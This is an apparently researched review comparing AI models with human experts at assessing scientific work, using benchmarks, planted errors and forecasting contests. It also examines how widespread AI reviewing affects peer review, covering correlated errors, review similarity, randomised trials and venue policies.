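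The model, GPT-6.2 Astra, must have drawn on earlier work about spanning trees, as any researcher would. But it can't have copied the solution, because the solution wasn't in the written record. Growth in what people have written may explain why ChatGPT learned to handle glass doors, but it doesn't explain how GPT-6.2 Astra found this solution.

In their paper, Collins and Thorne describe some fields, such as molecular biology, as "hypernormal", meaning that researchers agree so completely about methods and assumptions that progress consists of solving well-defined puzzles. They accept that machines could contribute to the research front of such a field, just as machines can learn to win games with fixed rules. They would probably reply that the spanning-tree problem is a puzzle of this kind. Computer scientists agree on what the problem is and what counts as a proof, so a model can solve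 it without knowing whom to trust or what people are saying at conferences.

This reply is partly right, but it doesn't fit well with their own description of hypernormal science, which they say is limited only by time and resources and doesn't need creativity. A problem that resisted experts for decades seems to have needed a new idea as well as more work. The reply could also make their theory impossible to test. They write that any field in which computers generate new knowledge "must be close to being hypernormal". If an AI discovery is the evidence that a field is hypernormal, no discovery could count against the theory. To avoid this, they would need to say in advance which fields are hypernormal, perhaps by measuring how far specialists agree about methods.

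The reply also changes the original conclusion, because dividing science into settled and frontier gets both cases wrong. A model found the spanning-tree algorithm, which was at the frontier, but the CERN custom was settled and a model missed it. It matters more whether the answer can be worked out from what people have written. A model can check a new proof against the rules of logic, but reasoning about particle physics won't reveal what physicists have agreed to leave out of their papers.

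## How do AI and experts compare when the right answer is known?

When an AI is scored against specialists' opinions, it gets no credit for being right where they are wrong. For some questions, however, researchers can find out who is right. The strongest models now often beat experts on these questions, which cover only part of what specialists do when they judge research.

### Agreement and accuracy

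Suppose a specialist answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and an AI agrees with the specialist on 80 of the 100. If the 20 disagreements are the specialist's 20 mistakes, the AI got everything right. If the AI instead repeated all 20 mistakes and added 20 of its own, it got only 60 right. More generally, if b is the specialist's accuracy and g is the proportion of questions on which the two agree, the AI's accuracy is at least b + g − 1 and at most 1 minus the difference between b and g. Agreement is guaranteed to equal the AI's accuracy only if the specialist never makes a mistake.

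A good reference standard therefore depends as little as possible on anyone's opinion. Proofs and computations are the best, because anyone with the skill can repeat them and get the same answer. Planted errors come next, because the researchers know they are there, although they may not know what else is wrong with the paper. Later outcomes, such as whether an experiment worked, don't depend on what anyone predicted, but luck affects them and they can take years to arrive. Expert consensus is available for almost any question, but it includes whatever mistakes the experts share.

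Errors found in published papers are more realistic than planted ones. But any collection of them leaves out the errors nobody has found, which may be the hardest to detect.

### Calculations in theoretical physics

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished problems from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to gravitation. A world expert in the right subfield could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring subfields would need much longer. One problem was to adapt a published calculation for a five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions, which took one of the original authors about a day. The researchers turned the answers into numbers that would be hard to guess, so they didn't need an AI judge.

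With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of about $2.30 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34. Two models that anyone can download, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, solved 27 and 21. Each agent attempted the full set only once, so the gap between 49 and 46 is weak evidence that GPT-6-Astra is the better solver.

Some of the weaker models' errors would have been obvious to a specialist. On the spacetime problem, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. Astra missed only one problem, and no other model solved it either. The task was to find an equation that produces a given curve, and the solution involved some play on the wording of the question.

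Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers marked its answers to several other problems wrong when they didn't match the experts' solutions. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every such case.

Errors in an expert answer key therefore limit the score that even a perfect solver can get. If four of the 50 answers in a key are wrong, a perfect solver scores 46, the same as a solver that makes four mistakes against a perfect key. When an AI makes fewer errors than the key contains, most of their disagreements come from errors in the key. Suppose the AI is wrong on 2% of questions and the key on 8%, independently, and they never give the same wrong answer. They will disagree on about 10% of the questions, and the key will be wrong in about four-fifths of those cases.

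Rechecking the disagreements fixes this problem but introduces a smaller one. It can raise the AI's score but never lower it, because a mistake shared by the AI and the expert doesn't show up as a disagreement. The two are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by accident, but they could both use the same faulty formula. Some of the experts had also used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Also rechecking a random sample of the matching answers would show how common such mistakes are.

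No physicist took the whole test, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that anyone has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of it. There is therefore no human score to compare with Astra's 49. The result does show that the best agents can do these calculations about as reliably as the specialists who set them, across more subfields than any one person knows.

A referee could use that ability to redo a paper's calculation instead of trusting it. But a referee also has to recognise when a calculation is impossible, and Astra was less reliable without web access. It solved 46 problems but wrongly rejected two solvable ones as impossible. If it had reviewed correct papers on those two problems, it might have said their results could not exist.

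### Planted errors

In an October 2026 preprint, Brian and colleagues tested 15 language models on reports of clinical trials with flawed methods, such as biased assignment of patients to groups. The human figures used for comparison come from an experiment published in 2008, according to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report. In that experiment, 607 reviewers assessed three trial reports, unaware that the researchers had planted errors in them, and found about 27% of the errors. The models found between 53% and 96%, with Claude Opus 5.5 finding the most.

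The 2008 material might have been in a model's training data, so Brian and colleagues added a second set, made up of randomised trials published in 2026 with the same 14 types of error. Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors in this set. Two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, marked the reviews blind against a fixed answer key, according to the Russian report *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026). A fixed key leaves less room for favouritism than asking a judge which review is better, though a lenient judge could still accept a vague remark as a match.

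The score on the newer trials makes it unlikely that Opus 5.5 was just repeating answers from its training data. But that data may have included the 14 types of error to look for, since the 2008 study describes them.

The comparison with people is less convincing because the 27% is for a single reviewer, and journals usually ask two or three. Three such reviewers working independently would together find about 61% of the errors, or fewer if they tended to miss the same ones. The best model still found far more than that.

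Reviewers also had no reason to list every error. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes what may be the same experiment, in which reviewers reported an average of three out of nine significant errors, and nearly a quarter reported one or none. A reviewer who finds that a trial assigned patients in a biased way may recommend rejection without mentioning the smaller faults. That gives the editor enough reason to reject the paper, but the reviewer scores only one in nine. This doesn't excuse reviewers who report nothing, and an author revising the paper needs the full list.

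Other models did much worse on a different set of planted errors. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

The type of flaw may explain much of the difference. Any textbook on clinical trials describes biased assignment, and the same 14 types of flaw appeared throughout Brian and colleagues' material. The flaws in Hamroun's articles were specific to each article's field, so finding them may have required knowing how people in that field work. The models also differed, and anyone can download two of the four that Hamroun used. Running Opus 5.5 on Hamroun's articles would help show how much of the difference comes from the models.

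*SciReview* also tests knowledge of a subject. A specialist inserts conceptual errors into an expert's research text, choosing errors that look plausible but have serious consequences. The rules exclude mistakes that a reader could catch by looking up a fact. The designers also filtered the errors by trying them on several leading models. This is a good way to find out what models miss, but it means the scores can't measure what share of ordinary errors a model would catch. Chandra and colleagues avoided this limitation by keeping problems that AI could solve.

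Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors, but objects that Brian and colleagues' test has little in common with ordinary peer review in the life sciences. The objection is fair about the verdict, because a life-science referee spends much of a report on whether the experiments support the authors' interpretation, and an answer key of 14 faults leaves this out. But a journal that publishes a trial with biased assignment has failed at its most basic task, and on this evidence human reviewers often let such faults through.

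Evidence from real errors, rather than planted ones, supports the same conclusion. Google's PAT, the multi-stage reviewing system, found 26 of 29 known errors in mathematics and computer science papers. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that AI agents are also finding errors that had gone unnoticed for decades in papers and reference databases. These discoveries are impressive because specialists had years to make them first. But they don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors the agents missed, and a news story about errors that turned out to be real is a poor guide to how often the agents reported errors that weren't there.

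### False alarms when errors are rare

How far an editor can trust an AI's warning depends on how often the AI flags sound papers and how common errors are, as well as on its detection rate. Suppose a journal runs an AI on 1,000 papers, 50 of which contain a serious error. The AI detects 80% of the flawed papers and wrongly flags 10% of the 950 sound ones. It will flag 40 flawed papers and 95 sound ones, so only about 30% of its flags will be right.

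The general formula is

share of flags that are right = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of papers with an error, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The table shows what happens when one of the three changes.

| Papers with an error | Errors detected | Sound papers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 99% | 10% | 34% |
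| 5% | 80% | 2% | 68% |
| 30% | 80% | 10% | 77% |

Cutting false alarms from 10% to 2% more than doubles the share of flags that are right, while raising detection from 80% to 99% hardly changes it, because most of the flags are on sound papers. A model that found 99% of planted errors could therefore still be wrong about most of the papers it flags. If every paper in a test contains an error, every flagged paper is flawed, even if the model flags papers at random.

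Even a low error rate per criticism can also easily produce a false-alarm rate of 10% per paper. If each review contains ten criticisms, and each criticism has a 1% chance of wrongly alleging a serious error, about 10% of sound papers will receive at least one such allegation.

Hamroun's study comes closest to measuring false alarms, because the models also reviewed the 200 articles without the planted flaws. They recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews (75.6%), and the rate for individual models ranged from 17.5% to 100%. Hamroun treats this as low specificity, meaning the models failed to recognise sound papers.

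That reading underrates the models. Recommending major revision isn't the same as alleging a serious error, and referees often recommend it for papers that later appear in good journals. Published articles can also have real faults, as the 2008 reviewers' record suggests. But the figure does show that the verdict is a poor warning sign. The model that recommended revision or rejection for every article didn't separate sound articles from flawed ones, so an editor could use only its reasons.

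People who use AI reviewers also complain about false positives. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) released their system, OpenAIReview, to the public and let users vote on its comments. About 59% of the votes were favourable (a ratio of 1.44 to 1). The most common complaints were about false positives and trivial points.

In the same study, six models together found 83.3% of the errors in a test set, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that different models find different errors. But combining models also increases false alarms. If each of six models wrongly flags 10% of sound papers, independently of the others, 47% of sound papers will get at least one false flag. An editor could require two or more models to report the same error, but would then miss errors that only one model finds.

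A checker can still be useful when only 30% of its flags are correct. In the example, a specialist could examine the 135 flagged papers instead of all 1,000 and still find 40 of the 50 errors. Only about 1.2% of the unflagged papers would contain an error. But an editor who treated the flags as verdicts and rejected all 135 papers would reject 95 sound ones.

False alarms also inflate counts of errors in the literature. The checker in the example would give an error rate of 13.5% when the true rate is 5%. *To Err is Human* (December 2025), listed in the peer-review newsletter Scalene, uses a language model to measure how common errors are in published AI papers. Any such count needs correcting against a sample that specialists have checked.

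### Choosing experiments

Researchers can test a judgement about what to do next against a later outcome, but not by searching for errors. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model or person being tested described each experiment in words. A separate AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, then wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the results. Everyone used the same agent so that programming skill couldn't decide the outcome.

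Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field before starting. They couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two researchers attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt.

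The score for each run is

compute multiplier = the expert's computing time / the model's computing time

where both times are for reaching the same result. If the best expert needed 40 hours on a graphics processor and a model matched the expert's final result in 20, its multiplier is 2. When the model ends up behind, the comparison uses the model's final result instead.

Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it reached results comparable to the experts' in less than half the computing time. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run. The comparison favoured the experts because it used their best attempt on each task, chosen after the results were known, but the model's average over six attempts. However, with only eight tasks, the interval is wide and the true advantage could be small. Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68 on seven of the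 tasks (interval 0.76 to 3.81), so it may have been no better than the experts.

A high multiplier also shows only that a model reached the expert's result quickly, not that it went on to do much better. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final results relative to the expert's had doubled only about every 14.6 months.

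The result counts against the idea that judgement about experiments is a human speciality. It applies most directly to work in which each experiment takes hours and produces a score, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results. An ecologist deciding where to place monitoring sites for ten years gets one attempt, and may never learn whether another choice would have been better.

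Judging an idea before anyone has tried it is harder. In a 2025 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, experts rated research ideas from people and from a language model, and other researchers then carried the ideas out. The AI's ideas were rated higher beforehand, but the human ideas scored higher on several measures once reviewers could see the finished work. An AI assessor trained to match the first ratings would have learned to prefer ideas that later scored lower on those measures. However, the second ratings were also expert opinion, so the study compares a less informed consensus with a better informed one, not with a known right answer.

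### Forecasting

Forecasting contests have clearer right answers, because an event either happens or doesn't. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on Metaculus, a forecasting site. A typical question on the site is how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The team of professionals scored 0.26 points more per question than the team of bots. The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

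Wilson calls the latest gap statistically insignificant (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 6 points in the bots' favour to 6.5 in the professionals'. This rules out a gap like the one in 2025, but either side could still have a real advantage.

When forecasters are ranked individually, however, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places. The bots do better as a selected team, since a team of all 274 scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals. Someone who could pick the best human forecasters in advance might still do better with them than with bots, although the professionals' share of the top ten places had fallen from nine a season earlier. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar tie on another test, between AI models and people with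 outstanding forecasting records.

These contests use the same kind of reference standard as Meehl's comparison of clinicians and formulas. But most of their questions are not about science, and forecasting a company's sales is different from predicting whether a laboratory result will hold up. In a closer test, specialists and AI would predict the results of replications before anyone runs them. The answers would arrive within a year or two, and neither side could influence them.

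### Importance and originality

A proof can show that a theorem is true, but not that it was worth proving. Nobody had published the answers to Chandra and colleagues' 50 problems, and a few might have made a publishable paper. But the researchers describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" work, in which a physicist applies known techniques to extend an existing result. They had advised contributors to publish anything important instead of submitting it. A test designed this way can't include problems whose solution would be a major discovery, so near-perfect marks on it don't show that an AI can recognise one.

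Originality can be partly checked. A thorough search can reveal that someone has already proved the same theorem, and an AI may do this search better than a referee who has only an afternoon for it. If the search finds nothing, the assessor still has to judge whether the work contains a new idea or only a new combination of numbers.

Which papers researchers later build on does not settle which papers were important, partly because early assessments affect that outcome. A paper that a leading journal accepts gets more readers than one it rejects, so the journal's judgement may look correct partly because acceptance brought the paper more readers. Citations also reflect the size of a field and its fashions, and an idea can be important long before anyone uses it.

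Chandra and colleagues think that AI agents currently lack physicists' "taste" in problems. In their experience, agents asked to propose new problems concentrate on details that people would find uninteresting. Agents are also poor at replacing a problem that proves too hard with a simpler one that is just as interesting. They acknowledge that they can't quantify these impressions and that others' experiences may differ. *TasteVal* doesn't contradict these impressions, because Jaffe and Sherburn gave every participant the problem and measured only what came after, even though their definition of research taste includes choosing interesting problems.

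In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The physics and error-detection results fit their description of verifiable tasks. Performance on open-ended tasks is much harder to measure, because importance is usually judged by what specialists think. Physicists have only a loose shared sense of which problems are interesting, according to Chandra and colleagues, and paid experts assessing the same economics paper barely agreed on how far it advanced knowledge. An AI that disagrees with one expert about a paper's importance may therefore have poor judgement, or it may agree with another expert.

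## What happens to scientific review when AI assessments are widely used?

Comparing one AI with one expert shows which judges better, but it can't show what happens when thousands of reviewers rely on the same few models, which may make the same mistakes. It also can't show how experts' own reviewing changes once they have an AI to help them.

### Shared errors

Averaging reviewers' scores helps because their errors partly cancel, but they cancel less if the reviewers tend to make the same errors. Suppose each of n assessors makes errors with variance V, and the errors of any two assessors have a correlation of r. The error in their average score then has a variance of

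(V / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The average of m assessors with unrelated errors has an error variance of V / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent assessors that the panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three assessors whose errors correlate at 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones. If their errors correlate at 0.8, they are equivalent to about 1.2, and adding more assessors would hardly help, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 1.25 here.

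A panel of AI reviewers can be less accurate than a panel of specialists, even if each AI is more accurate than each specialist, because the AIs may make similar errors. Suppose an AI's error variance is 20% lower than a specialist's. Averaging three specialists with uncorrelated errors reduces the error variance to a third of a single specialist's. Averaging three AI reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.8 reduces it only to about 69% of a single specialist's, which is about twice the variance of the specialist panel.

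Shared errors also make it easier for a fatal flaw to get through. If each of two reviewers misses the flaw with probability m, and r is now the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If two reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a flaw, both miss it 4% of the time when their misses are unrelated, and about 17% of the time when the correlation between their misses is 0.8.

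When a journal wrongly rejects a paper, the author can send it to another. If three journals each have an independent 30% chance of rejecting a sound paper, all three will reject it only 2.7% of the time. If all three instead follow the same AI, which also has a 30% chance of rejecting it and always gives the paper the same verdict, they will all reject it 30% of the time.

In these formulas, r is the correlation between assessors' errors, not between their scores, which also correlate because assessors recognise the same good work. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, analysed 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. Individual reviewers' scores correlated at 0.24 and panel members' at 0.38. The higher figure could mean that panel members judge quality more reliably, or that they share more errors, perhaps from reading the same reviewers' reports.

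Figures in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) allow a rough estimate of how much error AI reviewers share. AI scores for papers submitted to ICLR 2026 correlated at 0.49 with one another but at only 0.15 with human scores. Scores from two human reviewers at ICLR correlate at about 0.2, so the human consensus explains about 0.15² / 0.2, or 11%, of the variation in an AI's scores. AI reviewers have 49% of the variation in their scores in common, so about 38% is shared among them but not with the human consensus. The other 51% is specific to each AI reviewer.

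If the human consensus is right, the AI reviewers' errors correlate at 38 / (38 + 51), or about 0.43, and three of them are equivalent to about 1.6 independent assessors. This estimate favours the humans because it treats their shared mistakes as correct and anything only the AI reviewers noticed as an error. Baumann and colleagues also show that authors can tailor papers to AI assessors, which would work at every venue that used a similar model.

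### Are reviews becoming more alike?

Baumann and colleagues also compared the text of all 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, of which a detector had classed 15,899 (21%) as fully AI-generated. The researchers used a language model to turn each review into a list of numbers representing its content and wording, then measured how similar the lists were. Among reviews of different papers, the average similarity was higher between AI-written reviews (0.486) than between the others (0.467).

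This difference is small, with a Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread) of 0.29. If the similarities follow bell curves of equal width, a random pair of AI-written reviews would be more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. With more than 100 million pairs of AI-written reviews, even a trivial difference would have been statistically significant.

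The effect was much larger when the researchers had AI agents review 60 of the papers. The agents' reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for the human reviews (d = 1.47). Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the real ICLR reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1%. People who use AI at a real conference choose different models and prompts and may edit the result, which could explain why their reviews are less alike than the simulated ones.

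Similar wording doesn't prove that two reviewers raise the same problem. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, had GPT-6 Luna list the separate problems in each review and match them across reviews of the same paper. The measure is

overlap = problems in both reviews / problems in the shorter list

At ICLR, the average overlap between reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Authors still learned of nearly as many different problems. Three reviews together raised 19.0 in 2027, down from 19.9, and a third review added 5.46 that the other two had missed, down from 6.12. Some repetition is also useful, since an editor can take a problem more seriously when two reviewers find it independently.

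AI use probably explains part of the rise in overlap. In 2026 and 2027, two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Across five journal sources, the gap was 5.4 points. To test whether a shared AI style just made problems easier to match, Gusev had a model rewrite human reviews from before ChatGPT. The rewriting raised overlap by less than one point.

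But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have taken ideas from an AI and written them up in their own words, which a detector would miss. The papers may also have changed. Gusev checked the matching against other language models but not against people, which adds uncertainty. All four models tested showed a rise of 7.0 to 9.6 points between 2026 and 2027 on a smaller sample.

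The similarity of AI reviews also depends on how people build and combine the systems. In *ScholarPeer* (2026), a reviewer made of several AI agents scored 0.31 on a measure of diversity, compared with 0.43 for human committees and at most 0.25 for simpler AI systems. Models specially trained to write reviews scored only 0.01 to 0.02. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that panels with a single AI reviewer lost little variety for the *Nature*-family papers.

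Future models may learn from today's AI reviews, since some venues publish all their reviews. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that training models on AI-written reviews made their ratings closer together and their reviews less diverse. The experiments covered only two rounds of training and one family of models. Developers could avoid the problem by training on reviews known to be written by people, but these will be harder to identify as more reviewers use AI.

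### Similar criticisms, different scores

AI reviewers that write similar reviews can still disagree about which papers are best. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had six models rate 150 submissions to ICLR 2027. Rank correlations between models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. Average ratings on a 0–10 scale ranged from 3.95 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 8.43 for Jev, which gives a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Haiku rated 7% of the papers a weak accept or better, while Jev rated 99% that high.

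Differences in how AI reviewers rank papers are consistent with the evidence that their reviews are alike, because a score also depends on how much weight a reviewer gives each criticism. Suppose paper A lacks a comparison with the best existing method, paper B uses only one dataset, and two AI reviewers identify both faults. One deducts three points for the missing comparison and one for the single dataset, while the other does the reverse. If both start from 8, the first gives A a 5 and B a 7, and the second gives A a 7 and B a 5, so they rank the papers in opposite orders.

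Random variation lowers the correlations further. When a model rated the same paper twice, the rating changed in 5% to 38% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. The language models in this comparison rated papers without first writing a review, and most did almost no reasoning. Models that weigh written criticisms before scoring might agree more.

Low agreement between models may give a venue more independent assessments, but it can also mean that those assessments are poor. If the scores of two equally good models correlate at 0.15 and their errors are unrelated, each model's scores correlate with the papers' true quality at only √0.15, or about 0.39.

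Models that otherwise disagree can also share a bias. Leysen and colleagues changed only the authors' statement of how they had used AI. All six models gave lower ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points, so averaging the ratings would not remove the penalty. None of the models significantly penalised AI help with writing or code. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews and found no bias towards AI-written papers in AI-assisted reviews after accounting for the papers' quality.

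### AI feedback for reviewers

Two large randomised trials have tested using AI to help experts rather than replace them. In the first, the AI commented on reviews that people had already written. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 22,467 reviews at ICLR 2025 to receive feedback and 22,364 to receive none (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, since published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*).

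The system used five calls to Claude Sonnet 3.5. It asked reviewers to make vague comments specific, pointed out passages in the paper that might answer their questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. For example, one reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3. The researchers designed the system not to suggest new criticisms, so it could do little to make reviewers raise the same ones.

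Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received AI feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Some reviews assigned to get feedback received none, mostly because the AI found nothing to improve. Even if reviewers had revised none of those, the rate for the whole assigned group would be 22%. Two AI researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. But Thakkar and colleagues chose these cases from reviews whose writers had adopted most of the feedback, so the figure doesn't measure the average effect of offering feedback.

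The trial found no clear effect on acceptance decisions. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review assigned to feedback and 30.8% of papers with none. Based on the sample sizes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points, so a modest increase remains possible.

### AI use under two policies

In the second trial, reviewers could use AI while preparing their reviews. ICML 2026 had a conservative policy that banned language models and a permissive one that let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) took 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy and switched a random tenth to the conservative one.

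| Outcome | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' confidence (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Review quality, rated by area chairs (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Only the differences in average length and quality were statistically significant, and longer reviews may account for about half of the difference in quality.

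The researchers also took reviewers who were willing to work under either policy, randomly assigned them to one of the two, and compared their reviews on 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group. Scores differed by 0.002 points on average (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071), and rated quality hardly differed. In a later survey, however, 76% of reviewers who had used AI believed it had improved their reviews. About the same share said it had saved them time, which would be a benefit even if the reviews were no better.

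The trial compared policies, and many reviewers broke the rules. In the anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy, which banned AI, admitted using it, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using AI in a way that policy forbade. A detector classed 48% of reviews from the randomly assigned conservative group as human-written, compared with 35% from the permissive group.

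If the policy changed behaviour in only that 13% of reviews, its effect on their scores could be about eight times the average effect, from −0.5 to +0.6 points. The survey suggests that AI use differed much more between the groups (22.5% against 91.5%), which would limit the effect to about 0.1 points either way. The trial is therefore good evidence that a permissive policy changed decisions little, but weaker evidence that AI didn't influence the reviewers who used it.

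### Anchoring

A reviewer who reads an AI's opinion first may stick too closely to it, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. One ICML reviewer reported sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment", and some who avoided AI said they wanted to form their own view. Neither trial tested anchoring directly. An unchanged average score doesn't rule it out, because the AI's opinions could raise some scores and lower others.

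If reviewers of the same paper moved towards a common AI opinion, their errors would become more correlated. Averaging would then cancel out less of the error, so papers' average scores would be more spread out, provided that individual reviewers' scores varied as much as before. At ICML, the standard deviation of papers' average scores was 0.72 under the permissive policy and 0.74 under the conservative one, so there is no sign of this effect. But the permissive policy barred reviewers from asking an AI for its judgement, and they didn't all use the same AI. If two reviewers chose tools at the rates in the survey, where ChatGPT accounted for 53% of mentions, they would use the same one about 36% of the time.

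An experiment at NeurIPS in 2026 could provide better evidence. It randomly assigns participating reviewers to work without AI, with an AI they can question freely, or with an AI and more structured guidance. Area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which group each came from. The organisers also log every exchange with the AI, so they could check whether a criticism came from the reviewer or the model.

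### Does an expert with AI beat either alone?

Averaging an expert's score with an AI's doesn't always improve on the better of the two. Suppose the AI's typical error is 1 and the expert's is k. If r is the correlation between their errors, the average has an error variance of (1 + k² + 2rk) / 4. This is lower than the AI's own error variance of 1 when

k² + 2rk < 3

If the expert's errors are unrelated to the AI's, averaging their scores is more accurate than using the AI's alone, as long as the expert's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the AI's. If the errors correlate at 0.5, that limit falls to 1.3. Anchoring on the AI's opinion raises this correlation, so an expert who scores the paper before seeing that opinion is likely to contribute more.

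Direct evidence is scarce and old. *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance* (Livaudais and Iourovitski) reports a 2024 study with 60 reviewers and 100 manuscripts in physics, mathematics and machine learning. Another 73 people rated the reviews from 0 to 5, and reviews by humans alone averaged 3.3.

| AI tool | AI alone | AI with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Symby | 3.8 | 4.2 |
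| GPT-4 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

All three combinations scored higher than either the human reviews or the AI reviews alone. But the improvement over the AI alone ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 points, and the analysis did not account for the possibility that several reviews were of the same manuscript. Livaudais and Iourovitski also work for the company that developed Symby, the tool that did best. The ratings measured how good a review seemed, not whether its criticisms were correct. Current models are much stronger than those tested, so a human reviewer today might add less to an AI's review, or might mainly add knowledge of a field's norms, which AI reviewers often lack.

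### Current rules

Most venues that Kim and colleagues surveyed for 2025 and 2026 let reviewers use AI for some tasks but not to judge the work.

| What reviewers may do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Use no language models | CVPR 2026, ECCV 2026, AISTATS 2026 |
| Improve the language of their reviews | *Nature*, *PNAS*, CHI |
| Also get help with background or concepts | NeurIPS 2025, ACL Rolling Review |
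| Use AI without specific task bans, if they disclose it and take responsibility | ICLR 2026, COLM 2026 |

Confidentiality rules also differ. CHI and other conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery forbid reviewers from putting any part of a paper into a language model. *Nature* forbids this only with public or unsecured tools, and NeurIPS now bars reviewers from sharing submissions with any model it hasn't approved.

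Venues have trouble enforcing such rules. ICML found evidence of AI use in about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under its ban, and rejected 497 papers by reviewers who had broken it. In the survey, the share of reviewers who admitted using AI was about fifteen times higher, even though the organisers had excluded those they had caught. Rules about individual reviewers also do little to prevent shared errors, because every reviewer can follow the rules while most consult the same model.

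Some venues provide AI reviews themselves, as AAAI did in the pilot that *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* describes. In the ICML survey, 1,457 people answered a question about a similar trial at ICML; 54% supported it and 30% opposed it.

Funders are divided too. The European Research Council (ERC) set strict limits in March 2026. *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (ERC, 2026) allows reviewers to use AI to polish their language or look up a topic. They may not use it to assess a proposal's merit or to produce a summary as a substitute for reading the full proposal, even if the model runs on their own computer.

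UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, is changing its grant assessment to speed up decisions and respond to generative AI. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) describes eight measures and a target of sharply cutting processing times by 2031.

A UKRI-funded call for cybersecurity research went much further in using AI than the ERC would allow. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported in September that AI had eliminated half of the applications before any person read them. After protests, CRANE, the organisation running the call, agreed to reassess all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

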